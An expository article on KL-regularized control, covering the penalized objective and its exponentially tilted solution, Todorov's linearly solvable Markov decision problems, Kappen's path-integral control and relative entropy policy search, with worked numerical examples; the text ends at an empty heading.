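# KL-regularized control, from linearly solvable decision problems to the fine-tuning of language models

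## Policies, KL divergence and the penalized objective

KL-regularized control, or KL control, starts from a reference policy, a probability distribution over actions that describes some default behavior, and looks for a new policy that balances earning more reward against staying close to the reference. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy is from the reference. The idea comes from stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems subject to random disturbances. Researchers later used it in robot learning, then to train recurrent neural networks on music and dialogue, and from 2019 to train language models on human preferences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the objective "KL-regularised RL" and trace it to earlier work under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control".

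### Text generation as a decision process

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. Control engineers describe the same loop in different terms. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, equate the agent with a control algorithm, the environment with the plant, and the action with the control input. Engineers also tend to minimize a cost where reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, which changes only the sign of the objective.

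Text generation fits this scheme. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, take the state to be the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far, and the action to be the next token. The transition is deterministic, because the new state is the old text with one token added. The reward is zero until the model emits a special end-of-sequence token, when the finished response receives its score. Because the state is the full history, it has what the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that bears on the future. In many control problems, the state must be designed carefully to have this property, because long histories take a lot of memory to store.

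A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this distribution as the policy. A pretrained model is therefore a policy even before it is trained on a reward.

The value function V^π(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onward if π picks every later action. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity with the next action fixed at a. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For text, writing s + a for the text s with token a appended, it reads

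V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + V^π(s + a) ].

For the best possible policy, a maximum over a replaces the average.

Suppose a prompt asks for the length of the Nile in kilometres, and a small model can answer only "Long", "About 7000" or "About 6650". Each word or number counts as one token. The model begins with "Long" with probability 0.7 and "About" with probability 0.3. After "About", it continues with "7000" with probability 2/3 and "6650" with probability 1/3. A grader gives the three answers 0, 1 and 2 points, respectively. The value of the state after "About" is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, and the value at the prompt is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.4. Under the best policy, which always answers "About 6650", both values are 2.

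One can also treat the whole response as a single action, so that the state is the prompt alone and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes this response-level formulation from the token-level one. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a policy over tokens determines a policy over responses. In the Nile example, this policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mathematics of the penalty is shortest in the one-step form.

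### KL divergence

For two distributions π and π₀ over responses y,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average, under π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the probability under π to the probability under π₀. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, equals zero only when the two distributions agree, and has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters, because KL(π‖π₀) is large when π puts weight on responses that π₀ makes very unlikely, whereas KL(π₀‖π) is large when π gives very little probability to responses that π₀ makes likely.

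In the Nile example, the reference policy replies "Long" with probability 0.7 and "About 6650" with probability 0.1. A policy that always replies "Long" therefore has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the reference, while one that always replies "About 6650" has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Both policies are deterministic, but the second diverges more because the reference rarely gives that answer. The divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token, with the tokens generated under π, because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

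### The objective without and with a penalty

Plain reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward E_π[r]. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if exploration succeeded and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They list tasks, including translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, in which researchers had observed this kind of degeneration, with text becoming less fluent and less varied.

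A fair objection is that some tasks call for only the single best output, as the question about the Nile seems to. Korbak and colleagues partly agree for translation and summarization, but they reply that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The objection is weak for open-ended writing, where a model that could tell only one story would be useless.

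KL control subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The penalty coefficient β has units of reward per nat. Moving the policy further from the reference improves the penalized objective only if expected reward rises by more than β for each nat of added divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Write the divergence out as an average under π and put both terms inside one expectation:

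J(π) = β E_π[ r/β − log(π/π₀) ] = β E_π[ log( π₀ exp(r/β) / π ) ].

The quantity π₀ exp(r/β) is positive wherever π₀ is, but it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z π* for π₀ exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z = β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)]. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line for language-model agents.

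Exponential tilting produces π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizing. The result long predates its use in language models. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits the general formula to Donsker and Varadhan in 1975, and *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the version for finite sets in one line.

### Three answers, worked through

For the Nile question, the reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilted weights are 0.7, 0.2e ≈ 0.544 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing them by their sum, Z ≈ 1.983, gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The three terms of the divergence are about −0.24, 0.09 and 0.49, which add up to 0.34 nats. The total is never negative, even though a single term can be. The same calculation at other values of β gives the following results.

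| β | "Long" | "About 7000" | "About 6650" | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

When the KL penalty has a high weight, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy, whose expected reward is 0.40. With a very low weight, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best answer.

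At β = 1, the reference policy scores 0.40, which is its expected reward, because its divergence penalty is zero. Always answering "About 6650" scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is worse than keeping the reference. The optimal policy π* scores 0.68, and each of the other two falls short of it by exactly its KL divergence from π*, as the last line of the derivation implies.

Solving token by token gives the same probabilities. After "About", the highest attainable penalized value at β = 1 is log(2/3 × e + 1/3 × e²) ≈ 1.45. With this value as the reward for choosing "About" at the first step, "About" has probability 0.65. The probability of "6650" after "About" is 0.58, and the product is 0.37, as before. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, applies the same recursion to control, where a change of variable makes the Bellman equation linear.

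His slides also contain a one-step example that uses costs instead of rewards. A fair coin incurs a cost of 1 if it lands heads, and a controller may bias the coin at an additional cost equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. The expected total cost is lowest when the probability of heads is about 0.27. Tilting by exp(−cost) instead of exp(reward) gives the same value, 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The controller could rule out heads altogether, but lowering the probability from 0.27 to 0 would increase the KL divergence by more than it would reduce the expected cost of heads.

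### What tilting can and cannot change

The ratio between the probabilities of two responses under π* is their ratio under the reference multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Responses with equal rewards therefore keep the odds they had under the reference, which is how the penalty preserves variety among equally good answers. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged. So does doubling both the rewards and β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward.

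If the reference policy gives a response probability zero, the optimal policy does too, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) gives zero for any finite reward. Any policy that gave the response positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Todorov defines his control problems so that the controller is not allowed to make a transition that has probability zero in the uncontrolled system.

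An answer with a small reference probability can become common under π*, while one with probability zero cannot. Suppose the model could also give a fourth answer, with reference probability one in a million. To make it as likely as "Long" under π*, the grader would have to award it about 13.5β points, since log(700,000) ≈ 13.5. That is 13.5 points at β = 1 but only about 0.7 at β = 0.05. The reward needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a high enough score can make even extremely rare text common. This is the usual case in practice, because language models normally give every token some positive probability. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out good answers that the model seldom gave before, or bad answers that a faulty grader scores very highly.

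Knowing the formula for π* does not make it easy to sample from. The constant Z is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Korbak and colleagues point out that a given neural network may also be unable to represent π*. Training therefore adjusts the network's parameters to raise J(π) on sampled responses, and the resulting policy only approximates π*.

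### Three questions for every version

The derivation holds for any given π₀. The interpretation of a particular use of KL control depends on factors the derivation doesn't specify, including the choice of π₀.

In Todorov's problems, the reference is the passive dynamics, or how a system moves from state to state when nothing controls it. For Korbak and colleagues, it is the pretrained language model.

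Researchers give different reasons for keeping a policy close to the reference policy. Todorov treats the divergence as the control cost itself, a measure of how far the controller pushes the system from its natural behavior. Korbak and colleagues, writing when the penalty was already routine in language-model training, remarked that "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood" and proposed that its purpose is to keep the model's text varied. If the penalty guards against a faulty reward, it becomes less necessary as the reward improves, but if it preserves variety, it is still needed even with a perfect reward.

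The solution above assumes that the reference policy π₀ stays fixed throughout training. Some methods instead replace it at intervals with a more recent policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but its total distance from the original reference can keep growing.

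## 2005–2009: Control problems made linear by a KL cost

A single penalized choice has a closed-form solution, the exponentially tilted reference. Most control problems involve a series of choices, each of which affects where the next one starts. The Bellman equation links these choices, but it contains a minimization over actions at every state that generally has no closed-form solution. In 2005 and 2006, two researchers working independently described classes of problems in which the minimization does have a closed-form solution and the equation becomes linear. Both classes require a control cost that amounts to the KL divergence of the system's controlled behavior from its uncontrolled behavior.

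### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, wanted problems that a computer could solve quickly. He wrote that linear methods and convex optimization had made many hard problems easier but had done little for reinforcement learning, where the actions usually form a discrete list with no structure to exploit. He therefore replaced the list of actions with a controller that directly sets the probabilities of the states that may follow. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, later explained that an action label such as "go left" gets its meaning from these probabilities, which are continuous quantities.

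The construction starts from a Markov chain that runs without a controller and moves from state i to state j with probability p(j|i). These probabilities are the passive dynamics. The controller rescales them to

π(j|i) = p(j|i) exp(u_j),

where the u_j can be any real numbers that keep the probabilities summing to one. Each step then costs

q(i) + KL( π(·|i) ‖ p(·|i) ).

The state cost q(i) can be any non-negative function that equals zero at the goal states, where the process stops. The penalty coefficient β is 1 here, which only fixes the scale of the costs.

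Because u_j is the logarithm of π(j|i)/p(j|i), the KL term is the average of u_j under the controlled probabilities. Todorov interprets u_j as a price. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The KL divergence is the expected payment.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without a control cost, the problem would be trivial, because the best choice would be to jump to the lowest-cost state with certainty. Todorov chose the KL divergence for this cost partly because it is a natural measure of the difference between two distributions, and partly because it makes the minimization solvable.

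The reference in these problems came from physics or from a random walk. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the passive dynamics describe how the cart and pole move with the motor off, so any departure from them takes energy. On a grid, a random walk restricts each step to neighboring squares. Nobody had learned these dynamics from examples of good behavior or wanted to preserve them for their own sake, and a random walk is usually a poor way to reach a goal.

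### The optimal transitions and the linear equation

Let v(i) be the optimal cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from state i until the process reaches a goal. The Bellman equation for this class is

v(i) = q(i) + min_π Σ_j π(j|i) [ log( π(j|i) / p(j|i) ) + v(j) ].

At each state, the minimization is the one-step problem again, with −v(j) as the reward for moving to j. The solution is therefore the passive dynamics tilted by the desirability function, z(j) = exp(−v(j)), which is large where little cost remains:

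π*(j|i) = p(j|i) z(j) / N(i).

The normalizing sum N(i) = Σ_j p(j|i) z(j) is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The minimum itself is −log N(i), so the Bellman equation becomes v(i) = q(i) − log N(i). Changing the sign and exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm:

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p(j|i) z(j).

Each desirability is a weighted sum of other desirabilities. If P is the matrix of passive probabilities and G is the diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(i)), the system of equations is z = GPz. This derivation follows Todorov's supplement to *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. In his 2006 paper, he derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

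The factor z(j) in the optimal law does not depend on the state the system is leaving, so the controller needs one number per state, rather than one per state-action pair as in many ordinary methods.

To find z, Todorov starts with a vector of ones and repeatedly multiplies it by GP. The entry for a goal state stays at 1 because the cost there is zero and the chain never leaves. For the other states, each round multiplies the values by a fixed matrix T and adds a constant contribution from the goals. T contains the passive probabilities of moving between non-goal states, with each row scaled down by exp(−q). Each round therefore multiplies the error by T. If the chain can reach a goal from every state, the error shrinks to zero because probability keeps moving out of the non-goal states. In the long run, each round multiplies the size of the error by about γ, the largest eigenvalue of T,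 which is below 1. High state costs and frequent passive moves into a goal both make γ smaller.

Todorov argued that there is no reason to expect γ to grow with the number of states, and on randomly generated problems he found that the number of rounds did not change systematically with size. That argument is weaker for large maps. The controller depends on ratios between values of z, which can be badly wrong far from the goal even when the absolute errors are tiny. If a state is 1,000 steps from the nearest goal, that goal doesn't affect its z until round 1,000, so a long corridor needs many rounds however small γ is.

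With a direct solver, a problem in Todorov's class requires solving only one linear system. Todorov counts this as half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that solves a linear system to evaluate a policy, improves the policy, and repeats.

### A three-state chain

Suppose a system has states A and B and a goal. Left alone, it moves from A to B or stays at A, each with probability 0.5. From B it reaches the goal or falls back to A, again with probability 0.5 each. Every step that starts in A or B costs 1, so both rows of the linear equation contain the factor exp(−1) × 0.5 ≈ 0.184:

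z_A = 0.184 (z_A + z_B)

z_B = 0.184 (z_A + 1)

The solution is z_B ≈ 0.192 and z_A ≈ 0.043, which correspond to costs-to-go of 1.65 and 3.14. From B, the optimal controller moves to the goal with probability 1/(1 + 0.043) ≈ 0.96. From A, it moves to B with probability 0.192/(0.192 + 0.043) ≈ 0.82. It favors the move toward the goal more strongly at B because failing to advance makes a larger difference to the cost-to-go there. Falling back from B to A leaves a cost-to-go of 3.14 instead of 0, while staying at A leaves 3.14 instead of 1.65.

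| Controller | Expected total cost from A | Expected total cost from B |
|---|---|---|
| None (passive dynamics) | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Always moves toward the goal | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| Optimal | 3.14 | 1.65 |

Forcing every step adds a KL cost of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step. The optimal controller reduces this to an average of 0.52 at B and 0.22 at A by allowing an occasional wasted step. The figure for B is the average log ratio of controlled to passive transition probabilities, which is 0.65 when the system reaches the goal and −2.49 when it falls back to A.

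Starting from z_A = z_B = 1, the iteration gives (z_A, z_B) = (0.368, 0.368) after one round, (0.135, 0.252) after two and (0.052, 0.197) after four. After eight rounds, both values are correct to three decimals. Here γ is about 0.30.

The KL cost also favors states that offer several ways to succeed. Todorov illustrates this with a small graph in which two states are equally far from the goal. From one of them, every available move lies on a shortest path, so the controller leaves the random walk unchanged and the KL cost is zero. From the other, only one move lies on a shortest path, and steering toward it has a KL cost of about 0.6.

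### Shortest paths and ordinary decision problems

Todorov's first demonstration turned shortest-path problems into eigenvalue problems. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the edges of a graph, and every state outside the goal has a state cost of ρ. The KL cost of a step has a fixed upper bound, because the walk gives every available edge some minimum probability. As ρ grows, the state costs therefore dominate, and v(i)/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path from i. In the three-state chain, the shortest paths from A and B have lengths 2 and 1. The ratios are 3.14 and 1.65 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 50 they are 2.03 and 1.01, and rounding them down gives the correct lengths.

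On a small test graph, Todorov found that the values at ρ = 50, rounded down, matched every shortest-path length. The values at ρ = 1 were too large but almost proportional to the correct ones. The R² between the two sets of values before rounding was 0.997.

The 2009 article reports a much larger test, on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 connections. At ρ = 40 the method recovered every path length, from 1 to 15 steps, about five times faster than a dynamic-programming method that Todorov had adapted to the same task. He then repeated the calculation 500 times at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Some lengths were wrong at low values, and at high values some desirabilities were so small that the computer stored them as zero, but a fairly wide range in between produced neither error. The speed advantage is less certain than the accuracy because he had not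 thoroughly compared the method with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. The router map also suits the iteration, because no node was more than 15 steps from the destination.

His other early application was to ordinary decision problems, whose actions are symbols with arbitrary costs. He constructed a new problem by finding, for each state, passive dynamics and a state cost that give every original action exactly its original cost. Taking logarithms of the unknown probabilities makes these conditions linear, and they have a solution as long as the actions differ enough from one another and lead to the same set of possible next states. Solving the new problem only approximates a solution to the old one, because the new controller may also choose transition probabilities that none of the original actions produce.

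Todorov tried this on a grid with obstacles and two goals. Each action led to the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a random neighbor, at a random cost between 1 and 10. The R² between the optimal values in the original and new problems was 0.986, and the values were lower in the new problem because its controller had more freedom. A close match between values does not guarantee a good policy, but Todorov measured both in a later example, a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and 50 time steps. The R² was 0.993, and the approximate policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, compared with 64% more for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error.

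In this application the reference distribution has no physical meaning. Todorov computes it backward from the action costs, choosing the distribution that makes the KL formula reproduce them. Staying close to such a reference can't be valuable in itself, which supports reading his KL cost as a means of making problems solvable.

### Z-learning

Todorov also showed how to learn z without knowing P or q. The linear equation says that z(i) equals exp(−q(i)) times the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Someone who watches the uncontrolled system move from i to j at state cost q can therefore correct an estimate after every step:

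z(i) ← (1 − η) z(i) + η exp(−q) z(j).

The learning rate η falls over time. Todorov called the method Z-learning. It estimates the optimal cost-to-go while the system moves at random, without following the optimal policy. Q-learning, the standard method that can also learn this way, stores a value for each state-action pair, and each update takes a minimum over the next actions.

To compare the two, Todorov built pairs of grid problems with identical optimal values, one in his class and the other with symbolic actions. Both methods followed the same random policy, and he tuned their learning rates separately. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

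The 2009 article adds versions of both algorithms that act on their current estimates instead of moving at random, and Z-learning again did better. The Z-learning version has to correct for visiting states more or less often than the passive dynamics would, which requires knowing the passive probabilities. The comparison also favors Z-learning because the problems belonged to the class whose structure it exploits, while Q-learning had to estimate values for up to nine actions per state. The results show how much that structure helps where it exists, but they don't show that Z-learning can replace Q-learning in general.

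### Kappen's path integrals

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, had already obtained a linear equation for systems that move continuously in time. In one dimension, his system follows

dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ,

where b is the uncontrolled drift, u is the control and ξ is random noise with variance ν per unit of time. The controller pays ½Ru² per unit of time for its effort, a running cost V(x, t) that depends on the state, and an end cost φ.

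The cost is quadratic in u, so minimizing over u is easy, but it leaves the square of the slope of the cost-to-go J in the equation. Kappen substituted J = −β log ψ. The noise term then produces a second squared term of the opposite sign, and the two cancel exactly when β = Rν. The remaining equation is linear in ψ, which serves as the desirability function.

The condition β = Rν means that Kappen's quadratic control cost is a KL cost with coefficient β. Over a short time h, noise gives the next position a normal distribution with variance νh, and the control u shifts its mean by uh. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is u²h/2ν. Multiplying it by Rν gives ½Ru²h, the quadratic cost over that time. Todorov later showed that such continuous problems are limits of his discrete ones.

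Linearity lets one write the solution as an average over uncontrolled paths, which physicists call a path integral:

ψ(x) = E_passive[ exp( −(running cost + end cost)/β ) ].

The same formula holds for the three-state chain, where z_B is the average of exp(−number of steps) over random walks from B. Half of those walks reach the goal in one step, and they contribute 0.184 of the 0.192 total, so the solution depends mainly on the walks in which the uncontrolled system happens to reach the goal quickly.

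To find the best control at a point, Kappen simulates many uncontrolled paths from there. He removes paths at random at a rate of V/β, gives each survivor a weight of exp(−φ/β), and averages the initial random kicks with those weights. The optimal control pushes in the direction of this average, which favors the kicks that began low-cost paths.

Kappen's double-slit example shows that, although the formula is exact, estimating it from the passive dynamics works badly when success is rare under them. A particle must pass through one of two gaps in a wall halfway through its journey, and its final cost rises with its distance from the center. For a particle starting at the center, the nearer gap begins four standard deviations away, so only about three uncontrolled paths in 100,000 get through. With 100,000 paths, the estimated cost was wrong by up to about 6 at some starting points. Kappen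 then centered the simulated paths on the lowest-cost noise-free routes and corrected the weights for the change. With 100 paths per starting point, the largest error fell to about 0.1.

Noise can also change the optimal control. Kappen considers a particle that will reach two narrow slits, at positions +1 and −1, after a time T. If T is greater than 1/ν, the optimal control steers toward the middle, because the noise will probably carry the particle near one of the slits. The controller steers toward one slit only when less time remains. A controller that ignored the noise would steer toward one slit immediately and use more effort.

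Kappen traces the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger and credits Fleming with its first use in control. Dvijotham and Todorov write in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012) that Kappen and Todorov independently built on the same earlier results, which for decades nobody had used to solve control problems. Theodorou and colleagues brought path-integral control into robot learning from 2010, according to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025).

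### Adding solutions together

As Saxe and colleagues explain, the maximization in the Bellman equation is nonlinear, so someone who has solved two ordinary decision problems with different rewards must generally start again to solve one whose reward is the sum of the two. Solutions to a linear equation, however, can be combined, and in the 2009 article Todorov used this to build new controllers from old ones.

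Take several problems with the same passive dynamics, state costs and end states, which differ only in the final costs f_k charged at the end states. Suppose a new problem has a final cost f that satisfies

exp(−f) = Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k)

for some weights w_k. At the end states its desirability is then the weighted sum of the old ones. Because the equation is linear, the same holds at every other state, so z = Σ_k w_k z_k solves the new problem with no further optimization.

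Two adjoining rooms, A and B, have one exit to the left of A and another to the right of B. Passive steps go left or right with probability 0.5 each, and each step costs 1. If only the left exit is acceptable, z is 0.190 in A and 0.035 in B. If only the right exit is acceptable, the two values swap. If either exit is acceptable, z is 0.225 in both rooms, the sum of the values for the two single-exit problems.

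*Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) shows that the new controller is a blend of the old ones, each weighted in proportion to w_k z_k at the current state. In room A, the controller that seeks the left exit gets a weight of 0.84 and the other gets 0.16. The blend moves left with probability 0.82, the same probability that solving the new problem from scratch gives.

Todorov also applied the rule to a simulated two-joint arm, in a model with about 20 million states. The iteration converged in about 30 rounds and took less than two minutes of computing time. A blend of the controllers for two targets moved the hand to one or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way. He called these results preliminary.

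The sum rule applies only when desirabilities are added, which expresses a choice between goals, as with the two exits. If both final costs have to be low, the costs themselves are added, which multiplies their exponentials, so the rule does not apply.

### Limits of the class

The main restriction is that noise and control must act on the same parts of the system. Dvijotham and Todorov write that "anything that the control law can accomplish could also happen by chance", and the reverse also holds. A car whose engine pushes it along a road fits the class if the random disturbances also act along the road, but not if gusts push it sideways. Kappen notes that a force directly changes an object's velocity but not its position, so noise may enter only the velocity. Todorov considered this restriction a more significant limitation than the form of the control cost.

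The state cost can be any function, but the control cost must be the KL divergence, or its quadratic equivalent in continuous time. If the system can move in several directions, the condition linking noise to control cost must hold in all of them with the same β. The control cost is therefore higher where there is less noise, regardless of how much energy a real motor would use. Todorov suggests raising the state costs to offset a high control cost, which works until exp(−q) becomes too small for the computer to represent. Dvijotham and Todorov later extended the class to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, while keeping the equation linear. Their extension also changes the controller's sensitivity to risk, so it does not allow an arbitrary control cost either.

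Discounting, which makes later costs count for less, destroys the linearity. With a discount factor α below 1, the Bellman equation contains αv(j) instead of v(j), and exponentiating gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p(j|i) z(j)^α.

With discounting, the unknowns appear raised to a power, so adding two solutions no longer gives another solution. Todorov observed that the iteration still converged rapidly in practice. Problems with a fixed end time or a long-run average cost remain linear, but discounted problems are very common in reinforcement learning.

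Even when the equation is linear, it has one unknown for each state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. For a robot with many joints, the vector z is too large to write down, let alone solve for. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore discuss approximating z with a limited set of functions or estimating it from sampled paths.

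## 2010–2018: Limiting how far each policy update moves

A robot that learns from its own trials has a limited set of samples instead of the full table of transition probabilities in Todorov's linear equation. The policy that produced those samples determines which states and actions they cover. Researchers in robot learning also used KL divergence for this problem, but they measured it from the most recent policy, so the reference changed after every update.

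*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) presents the REPS method. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence, and policy search means improving a policy directly from observed trials. Peters (2007) described an earlier version in a technical report of the same title.

### What an update can lose

Peters, Mülling and Altün observed that the usual objective, expected return, does not include the data. An update based on return alone can adopt the best action observed so far in each state, which ends most exploration and often leads quickly to an inferior policy. Suppose a robot has tried two table-tennis strokes once each, and the better one happened to miss. If the robot then always plays the other stroke, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Similarly, if the robot has by chance tried only bad actions in some state, the new policy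 may avoid that state altogether.

van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, later described how this loses information. A learning system keeps its recent samples in memory, but older samples survive only through their influence on the current policy. Fitting the policy closely to the new samples can erase that influence. The reference in REPS is therefore worth staying near because of the experience behind it, and not, as in Todorov's problems, because departing from it is itself a cost.

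### From the natural gradient to a KL bound

The idea of limiting updates in this way grew out of policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises return fastest. Which direction is fastest depends on how distance is measured, and the ordinary gradient uses the Euclidean length of the parameter change. But parameter changes of equal length can alter the policy by very different amounts. If an action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), raising θ from 0 to 1 changes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 changes it only from 0.993 to 0.998. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 60 times larger for the first change.

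Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2002) used the Fisher information matrix F, instead of Euclidean length, to measure the size of a parameter update. F describes how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of F.

Kakade compared the ordinary and natural gradients on a system with two states, i and j. Staying in i earns 1 point per step and staying in j earns 2, but the system initially spends 80% of its time in i. The ordinary gradient gives more weight to frequently visited states, so the policy learned to stay in i faster than it learned to stay in j. The share of time in j fell from 20% to as little as 0.00001% before the policy recovered and reached the optimum. The natural gradient reached it about ten million times sooner. Kakade computed the gradients exactly, but a robot learning from samples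 would probably have stopped visiting j and never recovered.

In *Covariant Policy Search* (2003), Bagnell and Schneider derived a natural measure of distance between policies from the probabilities of the whole paths they produce. Peters and colleagues credit them with the insight behind REPS, that Kakade's step limit approximately bounds the KL divergence between the old and new path distributions. For a small parameter change d, that divergence is roughly proportional to dᵀFd.

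Course slides from McGill University note that the order of the two distributions doesn't matter in this approximation. For large steps, the order does affect the divergence. If the probability of one of two actions rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.020 nats in either order. If it rises to 0.99, the divergence is 0.64 nats with the new policy first and 1.61 with the old policy first.

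### The bounded problem and its solution

REPS drops the small-step approximation. Let q(s, a) be the observed distribution of state-action pairs, and let p(s, a) be the distribution that a new policy would produce in the long run. The method solves

maximize Σ p(s, a) r(s, a) subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ ε.

The distribution p must also sum to one and agree with the system's dynamics, so that the probability of entering each state equals the probability of being in it. Because the bound covers states as well as actions, it also limits small changes in action that would lead the robot into very different states. Peters and colleagues warn that too large an ε can destroy the policy and that a suitable value depends on the problem and the number of samples.

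With only one state, the solution follows from the penalized objective. Take any positive number η, called the temperature, and any policy π within the bound. Then

E_π[r] ≤ E_π[r] + η(ε − KL(π‖π₀)) ≤ ηε + η log E_π₀[exp(r/η)].

The first inequality holds because the term in brackets is not negative. The second holds because η log E_π₀[exp(r/η)] is the maximum of the penalized objective with penalty coefficient η. The right-hand side, known as the dual function g(η), is therefore an upper limit on the reward of any policy within the bound.

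The lowest of these limits is attainable. The slope of g at temperature η is ε minus the KL divergence between the exponentially tilted policy and the reference. The slope is zero at the minimum, so minimizing g finds the temperature at which the divergence equals ε, the maximum allowed. This temperature serves the same purpose as β, but the algorithm computes it from the data.

With many states, the requirement that p agree with the dynamics introduces one more unknown V(s) for each state, which acts as a value function. The reward in the formula becomes the Bellman error

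δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s),

where s′ is the next state, and the dual function becomes

g(η, V) = ηε + η log E_q[exp(δ/η)].

A standard optimizer can find η and V together because the problem is convex, so it has no false minima. In practice REPS replaces the average over q with an average over samples and estimates δ from observed transitions, which removes the need for a model of the system. If the latest policy π_k produced the data, the new policy is

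π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(δ(s, a)/η).

This is exponential tilting again, with the Bellman error in place of the reward. The robot then collects new samples under π_{k+1} and repeats the calculation. REPS can also learn from data from another policy. Peters and colleagues call the update exact, in contrast to the natural gradient, but it is exact only with respect to its estimates, which can be wrong when the sample is small.

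### A hard bound compared with a fixed penalty

For any one update, a bound of ε and a penalty with the matching coefficient give the same policy, but they behave differently when the rewards change. In the example about the length of the Nile, β = 1 put the optimal policy 0.34 nats from the reference. If the grader doubles every score and β stays at 1, the distance grows to 1.21 nats. With a bound of 0.34 nats, the policy stays the same because the matching coefficient also doubles, from 1 to 2.

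A bound also has the disadvantage that it can turn a small difference in estimated reward into a large change in policy, whereas a fixed penalty keeps the change small. Suppose two actions start with equal probability, and their estimated rewards are 0.01 and 0. With β fixed at 1, the probability of the better action rises only from 0.500 to 0.502. Under a bound of 0.11 nats it rises to 0.73, exactly as it would if the rewards were 1 and 0, because the algorithm lowers the temperature until the policy has moved the full distance allowed. If the difference of 0.01 is only sampling error, the bounded update makes this large change in response to noise.

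### Experiments with REPS

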